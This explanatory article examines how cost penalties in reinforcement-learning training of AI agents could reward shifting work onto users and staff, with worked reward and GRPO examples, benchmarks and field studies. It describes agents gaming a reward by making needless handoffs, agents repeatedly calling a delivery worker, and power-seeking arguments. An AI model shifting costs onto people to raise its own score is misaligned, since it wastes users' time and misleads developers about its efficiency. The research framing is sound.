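# AI agents shifting task costs onto users and human collaborators

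## Cost penalties on AI agents and the human effort they leave out

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps. Given an instruction, the model writes a command for a tool, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a company database, and uses the result to choose its next step. It repeats this until it marks the task as finished. People use agents to repair software, rebook flights and look things up in large collections of documents. The user often stays available while the agent works, and the agent may ask them to run a command, find a file, approve a purchase or finish the last step by hand.

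To make agents cheaper to run, some developers train them with a penalty for the computing resources they use. The penalty typically leaves out the user's effort. An agent that passes work to its user can therefore look cheaper to the developer, even though the user still has to do that work, perhaps more slowly than the agent would have. This kind of training could push agents to shift work onto users, but whether it does is an empirical question.

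### Outcome rewards and cost penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure for a programming agent. The agent receives a written request and an isolated copy of a codebase, then alternates between acting and reading the response from its tools until the attempt ends. Engineers call the whole attempt a rollout. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, runs several rollouts on the same request, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in the better ones more likely.

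An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on how the attempt ended. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) has about the plainest version possible. The agent earns 1 if its final change to the code passes every test, both those that check for the fix and those that check that nothing else broke, and otherwise 0. Passing after four commands and passing after four hundred earn the same 1. (The same setup adds separate deductions for long responses and for tool errors.)

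Rewarding agents only for success tends to produce waste. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to call a Python interpreter or a search engine for elementary arithmetic and simple common-sense questions. The answers may still be correct, so a reward based only on outcomes does not discourage these calls.

A *cost penalty* is an amount that the developer subtracts from an agent's training reward based on the resources the agent uses. Some penalties apply from the first action, others only once the agent exceeds a stated budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven training objectives, most of which include a cost penalty. One of the harshest gives an agent −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount, even if it solved the task. The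 paper cites Kimi K3 as a frontier model whose developers use this kind of step-shaped penalty. In the paper's experiments on two small models, agents penalized for exceeding the budget learned to save the resources it counted, and they succeeded within budget substantially more often than agents trained on task success alone.

Cursor's penalty for Composer 2 shows what a developer may choose to count. It has the form

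$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where *k* and *q* set the curvature and *x* is a weighted sum of six quantities. Four of them are counts of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes: tokens spent on reasoning, on tool calls, on the output of tools and on the final message. The other two are the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The slope of the curve is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, so the first units of effort cost the most and each later unit costs a little less. Cursor's reason is that a few needless steps annoy a user more on an easy request than on one that takes hundreds of steps anyway.

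Every item in *x* is a *charged cost*, meaning a cost that the penalty includes. An *uncharged cost* is a real cost of the task that the penalty leaves out. The user's work is an uncharged cost, since it appears neither in Cursor's sum nor among the budgets of Lamb and colleagues, which cover tokens, calls to outside programs, and steps in the environment. Cursor says its penalty is meant to give developers a better experience, and fewer tokens and turns usually mean a shorter wait. The penalty therefore roughly reflects the time a user spends waiting, but not the time the user spends doing part of the job.

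### Why developers charge agents for resources

The obvious reason to penalize an agent's tool calls is to save money. Each call uses computation and takes time, and some outside services bill for each use. *CARE-PO* (2026) explains that a call's output also stays in the agent's context, the text that the model rereads at every turn, so one unhelpful call makes every later turn more expensive. Chen and colleagues built a penalty that applies mainly to questions the model can already answer without tools, and cut average tool calls by 18 to 25 per cent compared with a standard training method while average scores rose. They also warn that a uniform penalty may discourage tool use on hard questions, where the model needs it.

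AI safety offers another, older reason. Researchers have worried that a capable agent would gather more resources and influence than its task needs, since resources help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalised this worry using Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes further and speculates that optimal policies will tend to seek large amounts of power and resources if they weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present. Both papers concern optimal behaviour in formal models, and a language model trained towards higher scores is far from optimal. Their results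 therefore support taking precautions more than they support predictions about today's agents.

Penalising resource use is one such precaution. Eric Drexler made the case for it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He argued that, contrary to a common assumption, optimising a system harder can make it less dangerous if its task is limited in space, time and scope, and if its objective penalises both the resources it consumes and its unintended effects on people. Planning and off-task activity use resources, so a system under strong pressure to economise has little to spare for schemes outside its task. Drexler added that the penalty on computation need not match its market price, because a developer can set the penalty to shape the system.

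Penalties on tokens and tool calls implement the first half of Drexler's proposal and leave out the second. The omission matters here because a person's labour is also a resource. A user can log in to systems that the agent cannot reach, spend money, telephone a supplier, or do the work themselves. An agent under a strict token limit could still use hours of a willing person's time, and it would look restrained on every penalized measure. Any list of penalized resources has this weakness, because the agent can use whatever the list's author did not think to include without penalty.

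Penalties meant for safety have caused related problems before. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed that some penalties for disrupting the environment gave an agent an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other agents. They traced the bad incentives to particular design choices and could remove them by changing those choices. A penalty on an agent's own resource use works differently, but its design could also create bad incentives.

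### The missing nightly report

Suppose a company's server produces a sales report every night, and one morning the report is missing. The user asks an agent to find out why. The explanation is very probably in the server's log, a text file where programs record what they did and what went wrong. The agent has permission to read the log, so it can either open the file itself or tell the user which command to run and ask for the output.

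| | The agent opens the log | The agent asks the user to paste it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent | Tokens for the command; a tool call, or several if the file is hard to find; rereading the log at every later turn | Tokens for the request; rereading the pasted text at every later turn |
| Cost to the user | A wait | Reading the request, breaking off other work, logging in to the server, running the command, copying the right part, and picking up the other work again |

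A log that the user pastes still takes up room in the agent's context, which limits how much the agent saves by asking for it. How much of that context counts toward the penalty depends on what the developer chooses to include. On Cursor's published list, a log that arrives through a tool counts as tool output, but there is no entry for text that a user supplies. This omission is not evidence that Composer 2 asks its users for logs. On the user's side, the penalty leaves out nearly everything in the right-hand column.

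### Cost shifting and warranted deferral

A *handoff* is any step, decision or expense that an agent passes to a person. The term is neutral, since many handoffs are sensible.

*Cost shifting* is a handoff that lowers the agent's charged cost while raising the total cost of the task, with no gain in information, authority or quality to justify it. The request for the log is a clear case. The agent had permission to read the file and could have done so with one or two commands, and the user contributed only the typing. If the user already had the log open, however, pasting it might take less effort than the agent's search for the file. The request would then lower the total cost, and nobody would have grounds to object to it.

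A handoff is a *warranted deferral* when the person has information, authority or ability that the agent lacks, or when the risk of an error outweighs the person's effort. Suppose the agent does read the log and finds that the report failed because a database password had expired. Only the user may issue a new one, so the agent should stop and ask, even if this takes the user a long time. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists login credentials and payment details among the things that people must often supply because agents lack them or cannot reliably infer them. It also lists the authority to override or halt an agent when the stakes are high. Real cases are often less clear than an expired password, and a workable criterion has to weigh the value of the person's answer against the effort of giving it.

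Cost shifting describes an effect on costs and implies no motive. It requires only that the charged cost went down, the total cost went up, and nothing justified the difference. The agent in the example might ask for the log because its training text contained thousands of support conversations that open with that request, because an earlier tool call failed, or because it was instructed to be cautious. Reinforcement learning could make the habit more frequent even if the model doesn't represent the user's time at all.

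### What agent evaluations record about people's work

Showing that the total went up requires measuring the person's share, which evaluations of agents have mostly not done. In their survey, Zou and colleagues complained that the field concentrates on agents' accuracy and ignores the burden on the people who work with them. People give varying amounts of time and attention, they wrote, "yet no standard metric captures this human workload". One of their examples is CoELA, a system of cooperating agents that its evaluators scored on improvements in transport rate, without accounting for what coordination demanded of the people involved. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the same complaint, describing people's time and effort as a critical cost that remains "unsystematically quantified".

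By 2026 this was only partly true. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the survey, includes "interaction cost" among its measures and reports results from six domains. In one example, an agent has to rebook a flight. It gets the booking right whether the user is an equal partner or takes the lead, but it needs 50 per cent more turns when the user leads. Language models play the users, so the extra turns are a count of messages, not a measure of a real person's time. *JarvisBench* (2026) counts how often an assistant asks for its user's judgement and reports the improvement in score per request. Each request counts as one, however long the answer takes. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) comes closer to measuring the burden itself. Recruited participants did tasks and rated their own workload on an established questionnaire, and the study then tested whether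 an agent could predict the ratings.

Researchers now count interactions, and some study felt effort, but evaluators have no common measure that they apply routinely. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports running time and memory, and leaves supervision, correction and rework by people to later studies in the field. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that evaluations track the questions agents ask people, alongside computing and elapsed time. Zou and colleagues kept their complaint in a revision of the survey that cites work from 2026.

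A success rate is a poor substitute for a measure of human effort. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) works through the arithmetic for a hypothetical organisation where agents handle 80 per cent of cases and people handle the rest. If the remaining cases used to take twice the average time, they accounted for 40 per cent of the original hours. If each now takes 50 per cent longer, perhaps because the person must first work out what the agent did, they take up the equivalent of 60 per cent of the original total.

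## How work, spending and checking pass from agents to people

In that hypothetical organisation, people received work because agents failed to finish some cases. An agent can also pass work on by asking people to do it, and a one-line request may take its user ten minutes to carry out.

Most handoffs take one of a few routes. The agent may ask someone to run a command, supply a file or a fact, approve an action or a purchase, or do something by hand on a phone or website. It may transfer a whole case to a staff member, or deliver finished work that somebody else has to check and repair. The routes differ in what the agent saves and who takes on the work or expense, and some leave almost no trace in logs or accounts.

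### Running commands and pasting output

In the earlier example, the agent saves itself a tool call by asking the user for the server log, along with any retries if the command fails. The user handles those retries instead, reporting each error and getting another command to try. One request can turn into an hour in which the agent writes one line at a time and the user does the rest of the work.

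A transcript of the conversation includes the request, the pasted output and the time of each message, but not how much work the user did between messages. In a nine-minute gap, the user might have been looking for a password the whole time or eating lunch. The developer would have to ask the user or record their screen to find out.

Evidence on how common such requests are is anecdotal. In *LLM keeps asking for confirmation to cost me fast request quota*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one customer complained that the agent kept replying with a tutorial on how to make a change instead of making it. Another had given the agent a standing instruction to use its own browser tools and not to ask them to test things.

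Others in the thread offered explanations unrelated to saving tokens. One was that some models take requests literally, so they respond to a message that only describes an error by explaining it. The behavior also seemed to vary by model, as one participant saw it often with DeepSeek V3 but rarely with Claude. A few users' complaints aren't enough to establish how often this happens or why, and the models they name are now old.

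### Files and facts

Asking the user for a fact is often the least work for everyone. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing web tasks with an agent in their browser. Participants often left out preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. Only the user knew these preferences, and a short question at the start would probably have taken less effort than the correction.

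Other questions have answers that the agent could look up. A customer-service agent with access to the company's records can check which plan a caller has. Asking the caller instead saves the agent a database query, but the caller may have to go and find a bill. The saving can be larger with files, because an agent searching a shared drive might open a dozen documents before it reaches the right one, and all of them stay in its context. A user who put the file there last week can find it in seconds, but one who has never seen it has to do the same search by hand.

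An agent's needless questions are hard to identify afterwards because they look just like necessary ones in the transcript. To tell them apart, a reviewer also needs to know what the agent had permission to read and how hard the answer was to find, information that few transcripts include.

### Approvals and the spending that follows

When an agent asks to buy something, the user has to stop what they are doing, read the request and decide whether to consent. If they agree, the purchase also costs money, and that expense may be a far greater burden than the interruption.

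Asking for consent is often worth the user's time, because the user has authority that the agent lacks. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes one user whose assistant found a tax notice in their email, worked out that they had not finished a reconciliation, asked for their credentials and then closed the matter. The user had little to do because the assistant handled the tedious part. Most people would want an assistant to ask before it logs in to their tax account.

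The expense needs its own justification. Suppose the nightly report failed because the server ran out of memory. The agent could rewrite the report's database query to use less memory, which might take a dozen tool calls, or it could ask the user to approve a bigger server at $40 a month. Approving the server takes the user ten seconds and saves the agent those calls, but it costs the company $480 a year.

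The user consented, so nobody exceeded their authority. But the user may not have known that a free repair was possible, because the agent never looked for one. Approval authorizes the spending but doesn't establish that the purchase was good value. The charge appears in the company's accounts as a line on the cloud provider's bill, but nothing links it to the tool calls that the agent avoided.

Approval logs typically record that the user clicked "yes", and when, but not whether the user read the request. If a user grants nearly every request, the agent may be asking about things that nobody would refuse, or the user may have stopped reading, and the approval rate doesn't show which. Needless prompts waste a little time, but if the user has stopped reading, the prompts also fail as a safeguard, because the user would approve a dangerous request too. Guo and colleagues say that current agents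 often carry on past critical decisions or ask for confirmation that nobody needed.

Answering an agent's needless question takes time, and under some billing arrangements it also costs the user money. The customer who started the Cursor thread had an allowance of "fast requests", and every reply like "yeah proceed" used one up. By their own estimate, these replies wasted half the allowance. There is no evidence in the thread for the suspicion, also raised there, that Cursor did this on purpose to sell bigger plans.

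### Steps on a phone or a website

Agents have to leave some steps to the user because only the user can perform them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in this situation. In its telecom tasks, a customer's mobile phone has a fault, such as a missing data connection. The agent has 13 tools, which all work on the phone company's records. The customer has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, half for reading its state, such as the status bar, and half for changing it. The agent can switch on roaming for the customer's line, but only the customer can turn off aeroplane mode.

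A *simulated user*, a language model that stands in for the person during training or testing, plays the customer. It has the phone tools and uses them when the agent asks. Formally, the setting is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The agent and the simulated user share a world, but each sees only part of it. Only one acts at a time, by sending a message or using a tool.

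The agent is justified in handing steps to the customer here, because the customer is holding the phone and the agent cannot fix it without their help. This applies only to steps the repair needs. An agent might still send the customer through five settings when the symptoms pointed to one.

The telecom score would not register the difference. It depends only on checks of the final state of the world, such as whether the phone has service. If the phone works at the end, the agent passes, whether the customer changed one setting or a dozen. The formal model leaves room for something better. Its reward is a function

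$$\mathcal{R}: \mathcal{S} \to [0,1], \qquad \mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}_{world} \otimes \mathcal{S}_{history}$$

where the state $\mathcal{S}$ includes the history, a log of every action and message by both players. A reward could therefore subtract something for each step the customer takes, without any new data. The telecom tasks simply don't use the history this way.

Barres and colleagues report that, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, a task cost on average $0.086 for the agent and $0.059 for the simulated user. The second figure is the price of running a language model. A real customer would spend minutes working on their phone, and some would find it much harder than others. The benchmark's simulated customers also differ in this way. One is an office administrator who handles ordinary phone settings with ease, and another is a retired librarian who can become alarmed when asked to reboot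 the phone. Agents tended to succeed more often with the administrator. A success with the librarian gets the same score no matter how many anxious exchanges it took.

In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the agent every tool, including the customer's, and a written summary of the problem. Adding the customer back lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Part of that gap may come from the summary, which also told the agent what counted as success. Still, both models did worse at guiding someone through a repair than at carrying it out. An agent that has the choice therefore has a reason to do the work itself, since each step it passes on is another chance for a misunderstanding. Both models date from spring 2025, so the gap may be quite different for newer ones.

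People often take over from web agents without being asked. The participants whom Guo and colleagues observed did so when an agent got stuck in a loop, struggled with a drop-down menu or ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. On ten set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps in 93 seconds and the person took 1.6 steps in 24 seconds. On tasks that participants chose themselves, the person took only 0.9 steps in 14 seconds. People accounted for roughly a fifth of the acting time on the set tasks and a sixth on the tasks they chose.

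These logs record who took each step and how long it lasted, so they show human work more fully than an ordinary transcript does. They still understate the burden on people because they assign time only to whoever was acting. The minute and a half that a participant spent watching the agent counts as the agent's time, even though someone who has to be ready to take over can't do much else.

The same failure also creates more work for some people than for others. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by when and how they intervened. One group rarely stepped in, while another intervened late and then usually kept control, finishing the task by hand. An agent that leaves a form half complete will leave more steps for users in the latter group, although it may use the same number of tokens for both.

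### Transfers to staff

When an agent cannot finish a customer's request, an employee may have to. Companies log conversations with customers in detail, so the extra work is easier to trace than it is for a user working alone.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. It involved 647 remote gig workers in customer service and 680,676 chats. For the first half of August 2024 everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent while the other 345 continued without one. The agent attempted only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8 per cent of the total. Its supervisors handled the remaining chats themselves, often several at once.

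Alibaba also ran a monitoring algorithm that could pass a chat to the supervisor when the customer's problem went beyond what the agent could do (a *technical escalation*) or when the customer showed frustration or doubt (an *emotional escalation*). Supervisors could take over on their own judgement before the algorithm reacted.

The agent started 11,069 chats, and people had to take over 65 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues compared each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

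| Outcome of the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in early | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
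| No escalation | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Every kind of escalated chat took longer than it would have if a person had handled it from the start. The average chat time for standard problems still fell by 16.8 per cent because the chats the agent finished alone were so short. A manager who saw only the average would miss the customers whose chats got longer.

Emotional escalations had the worst results. After taking over, supervisors replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and put less effort into finding information or proposing solutions than in other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm reacted too late, when the customer was already so annoyed that the supervisor saw little hope of recovery. In support of this, ratings fell less and supervisors stayed engaged when they stepped in early. But customers who lose patience with an agent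 might also have been harder for a person to please, even though the researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, including features of the customer and the supervisor.

Escalations took up customers' time and created extra work for workers that did not show in their wages. Alibaba paid workers for each standard chat, whether they supervised the agent or handled the whole chat themselves, so they earned nothing extra for taking over an angry customer's chat. The company's session logs record each takeover and the number of messages the worker sent afterwards. That number is a better measure of labour than the chat's duration, because workers in the study had about three chats open at a time.

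The agent also saved its supervisors some time on chats that it could not attempt. They handled these chats 1.8 per cent faster than their colleagues did, received ratings 0.09 points higher, and switched away less often. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2 per cent, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. Counting only the agent's escalations would therefore make the system look worse than it was.

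The experiment does not show whether a cost penalty makes agents transfer more, because it compared chats with and without the agent, not agents that Alibaba had trained in different ways. A separate algorithm or a supervisor triggered the escalations. In the largest group of escalated chats, the algorithm had classified the customer's problem as beyond the agent's ability.

Transfers are becoming easier to count for commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that since May 2026 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, has counted conversations that an AI started and a person finished as a separate category for billing. Regulation may provide more data, as New York City proposed in October 2026 that businesses keep records of every automated customer interaction for three years.

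An agent can also save the company an employee's time at the customer's expense by keeping the customer in a loop of menus and canned answers instead of transferring them to a person. From January 2027, a California law will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes of the request, or to book a call back within one business day. Even after a transfer, customers may have to explain the problem again. PYMNTS describes a system from Genesys, another supplier of customer-service software, that should prevent this by passing the full history to the person who takes over.

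### Checking and repair

An agent can mark a task as finished without running tests or rereading its output, leaving someone else to find out whether the task is done. The extra work may fall to the user, a colleague who reviews the output, or someone who runs into the mistake months later. It is hard to trace back to the agent because the agent's log ends with an apparent success and the repair happens elsewhere, often under a different person's name.

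*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial run in 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial timed whole tasks, so the result includes time spent writing prompts, waiting, and checking and correcting the output.

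The trial found a slowdown with earlier tools. METR's follow-up with later tools pointed towards a speed-up, though METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed remains more relevant than the slowdown. If experienced people can misjudge so badly how a tool affects their working time, an agent's maker can't safely estimate the burden of checking by asking users whether the agent saved them time. The trial did not examine why the tools behaved as they did, so it offers no evidence that a training penalty moved work onto anyone.

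In customer service, repairing a failed answer often takes a second conversation. After 43 per cent of chats in the Alibaba data, the customer contacted the platform again about the same problem within a week. That figure includes chats with no AI agent, so it mostly measures how hard the problems were. But it shows why a firm should link related conversations. If the firm counts each chat separately, a failed answer looks like one finished chat followed by another, and the customer's extra effort isn't counted.

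Sometimes an agent takes up the time of someone who is neither the user nor an employee. Mint reports that Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. This led to bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund, and Sanjeed had to step in to stop the assistant's calls to the delivery worker, who told him that the phone was ringing every minute and that he could not do his job. Sanjeed knew how much trouble the errand had caused him, but the delivery worker's lost time would not appear in the assistant's log, and probably not in any other record.

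### People hired to finish an assistant's tasks

Some companies employ people to do tasks their AI assistants can't. In autumn 2026 CNBC reported on three of them, Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo. According to a summary of the report by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, Wajo uses people for phone calls and CAPTCHAs. Dazzle has people check its agent's recommendations and take over tasks that its software can't handle with confidence. Duckbill accepts work from other companies' agents, divides each task into pieces that people can complete reliably, and sends these to its contractors.

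Marissa Mayer, who runs Dazzle and formerly ran Yahoo, described a customer who wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass top for a table. The agent confused the two kinds of glass and started to investigate whether the tabletop would fit in the window. A person then took over. *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same companies, quotes Mayer as saying that the person sorted it out in seconds, whereas the agent would have used a ridiculous number of tokens or perhaps never found a good solution.

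This handoff saved the agent's tokens and, if Mayer's account is right, lowered the total cost too, so it was not cost shifting. Dazzle pays for both the tokens and the worker, so it has a reason to compare the two costs and to notice if its agent starts asking for help too often. When an agent hands work to an unpaid user instead, the developer pays only for the tokens.

Even when a company pays for the human labour behind an agent, users may lose privacy in ways the company's accounts don't record. *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Meta has been testing a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal assistant. Contractors quietly handle some of the phone calls that users ask Muse to make. Meta pays them, but a user who believes that only software is involved may reveal things they would not tell a stranger. Vesti.bg raises the same concern about assistants in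 general, and adds that Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their contractors.

Agents can also hire people directly, at a stated price. Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a website with more than 11,000 job advertisements. One offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. In another case, an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low. Whoever funds such an agent can see what the help cost. If the agent had asked its own user to fetch the beer, the errand would have taken just as long, but the agent's budget would have included only the tokens used to make the request.

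## How a penalty on the agent's own costs rewards handoffs

Whether training would teach an agent to pass more errands to its user depends on the reward. The simplest reward with a cost penalty is

$$R = S - \lambda a$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, $a$ is the agent's own cost in cents, and $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the developer subtracts for each cent. The total cost of the task is

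$$T = a + h$$

where $h$ is the value of the time and money that a person puts in. Since $h$ does not appear in $R$, an agent can raise its reward by lowering $a$ even if $h$ rises by much more.

### When a handoff raises both the reward and the total cost

Suppose an agent can do a job alone, with success probability $p_0$ at a cost of $a_0$, or hand part of it to a person, with success probability $p_1$ at a lower cost of $a_1$. To keep the algebra short, assume that the person spends nothing when the agent works alone. The expected reward is $p - \lambda a$, so the handoff scores higher when

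$$\lambda (a_0 - a_1) > p_0 - p_1$$

In words, the penalty that the agent avoids has to exceed the drop in its chance of success. Total cost rises when the person spends more than the agent saves. Both things happen when

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{\lambda} < a_0 - a_1 < h$$

This reward does not limit $h$. The agent earns the same reward for a request that takes the user six minutes as for one that takes six hours, provided the agent's cost and chance of success are the same.

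A higher total cost can still be worth paying if the person's help makes success more likely. One way to allow for this is to put the person's cost into the score:

$$R_\mu = S - \lambda (a + \mu h)$$

The *weight on human cost*, $\mu$, is how much one unit of human cost counts relative to one unit of the agent's own. At $\mu = 1$ the person's cost counts in full, and at $\mu = 0$ the formula reduces to the original reward. If a handoff raises the expected score at $\mu = 0$ but lowers it at $\mu = 1$, training on the original reward encourages it even though, by the developer's own weighting of cost against success, it is a net loss once human cost is counted. The formula still leaves out anything that $S$ does not measure, such as whether a decision was the user's to make.

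The table below shows how large the gap can be in the case of the missing sales report. All the inputs are invented. The agent can read the server log itself or ask the user to paste it. The user's time is worth $60 an hour, and the developer subtracts 0.002 points of reward for each cent the agent spends.

| | Agent reads the log | Agent asks the user for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cost | $0.40 | $0.05 |
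| User's cost | None | $6.00 (six minutes) |
| Chance of success | 90% | 90% |
| Expected reward | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Total cost | $0.40 | $6.05 |
| Expected score with the user's cost counted in full | 0.82 | −0.31 |

Asking scores 0.07 more, although it makes the task about fifteen times as expensive. The agent saves 35 cents by asking, which adds 35 × 0.002 = 0.07 to the reward, so asking scores higher unless its success rate falls by 7 percentage points or more. If asking worked only 85 per cent of the time, the user would do six minutes of work for a worse chance of an answer, and the reward would still favour asking.

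Doubling $\lambda$ doubles that margin to 14 points, so a developer who penalises a wasteful agent more harshly also strengthens its incentive to hand work over. But counting even a little of the user's cost would remove that incentive in this example, because the two options break even when $\mu$ is 35/600, or about 6 per cent.

Some penalties are nonlinear. Cursor's published penalty for Composer 2 grows more slowly as effort accumulates, so avoiding ten tool calls adds more reward in a short task than in a long one. Lamb and colleagues studied step-shaped penalties, under which a handoff adds no reward when the agent is well within its budget but adds a lot when it keeps the attempt from going over. An agent trained with such a penalty might learn to ask for help mainly when its budget is about to run out.

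### How GRPO can magnify a small saving

A difference of 0.07 looks minor beside the full point that an agent earns for success. Some training methods enlarge it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. For attempt $i$ in a group, it computes

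$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

This number is the attempt's *advantage*. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, including the tokens in the sentence that asks the user for the log. Training makes these tokens more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the log task and all succeed. It reads the log in seven, earning 0.92 each time, and asks the user in one, earning 0.99. The mean reward is 0.929, and the population standard deviation is 0.023. The attempt in which the agent asks the user gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38.

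These figures do not depend on $\lambda$. The two rewards differ by $35\lambda$, so $\lambda$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A developer could cut the penalty to a tenth of its size without changing the advantages. *APR* (2026) describes this problem for penalties on long answers, and *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), which studies models that can call tools to inspect an image, proves that it arises with a penalty on each call. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, which stops the cancellation once the penalty is tiny.

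Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, the only success among eight attempts at a hard problem would also get an advantage of 2.65. When all eight attempts succeed, GRPO updates the model as if the developer had rewarded asking the user with 1 point and reading the log with 0. The seven attempts that did the job unaided receive negative advantages even though they succeeded. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out the same effect in groups where nearly every answer is correct, since answers of above-average length may receive negative advantages.

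If one of the seven attempts that read the log fails and earns −0.08, that failure accounts for most of the spread in rewards, and the difference between asking and reading shrinks to about 0.21. In this mixed group $\lambda$ matters again, and cutting it to a tenth of its value would narrow the difference to about 0.02. Clipping negative rewards to zero would change these figures slightly.

| Advantages in a group of eight | Attempt that asked | Successful attempts that read the log | Failed attempt |
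|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 2.65 | −0.38 | None |
| One fails | 0.56 | 0.35 | −2.64 |
| All succeed, no division by the standard deviation | 0.061 | −0.009 | None |
| One fails, no division by the standard deviation | 0.186 | 0.116 | −0.884 |

On easy tasks, every attempt in a group will often succeed. At a success rate of 90 per cent, all eight attempts succeed about 43 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44 per cent of groups of eight would be either all right or all wrong. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from such groups, because no attempt did better than any other. A cost penalty breaks the tie, and the model then learns only about cost from these groups.

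The pressure to ask continues as asking becomes more common. When four of eight successful attempts ask the user and the other four read the log, the advantages are 1 for asking and −1 for reading. Once all eight ask, their rewards are equal and the pressure stops. But by then no attempt in the group reads the log, so nothing in the group would push the model back toward reading it.

A similar problem arises in groups where every attempt fails, because the failure with the smallest penalty gets the highest advantage. An agent that cannot do a task would score best by quickly asking the user for something and giving up, which also wastes the user's time. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses this problem for penalties on answer length and proposes applying the penalty only to correct answers, so that all failures score the same.

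Several methods avoid this magnification. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by response length. That division gives short successful attempts larger updates per token, so it could favour a quick request to the user. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because it would inflate tiny differences between correct answers. *When Should a VLM Look?* keeps the division for task success but not for the penalty on calls. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) standardises rewards and costs separately before weighting and adding them, so that changing the weight on a cost does not also rescale everything else.

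In the log example, dropping the division reduces the advantage of asking from 2.65 to 0.061, and a smaller $\lambda$ would reduce it further. The agent is still rewarded for asking, because these methods shrink the incentive but don't reverse it. A developer can also discard groups in which every attempt succeeds, as the DAPO method does under a pass-or-fail reward. This removes the largest advantages for asking if the developer checks only for success. If the check uses the full reward, the group stays in because the difference in cost makes it look informative.

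### What has to be true during training

The penalty can teach an agent to make requests only if training includes a person or simulated user who does what the agent asks, succeeds often enough, and adds little or nothing to the agent's penalty. The agent also has to try asking now and then, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

Much agent training involves no user. The models that Chen and colleagues trained had only a search engine and a Python interpreter. A request to a user in that setting gets no reply, and an attempt that ends with one fails. In the log example, such an attempt would earn −0.01 instead of 0.82, so training would discourage asking, even when it is necessary, whatever the size of the cost penalty. This might teach an agent *silent guessing*, going ahead on an assumption when it should have asked.

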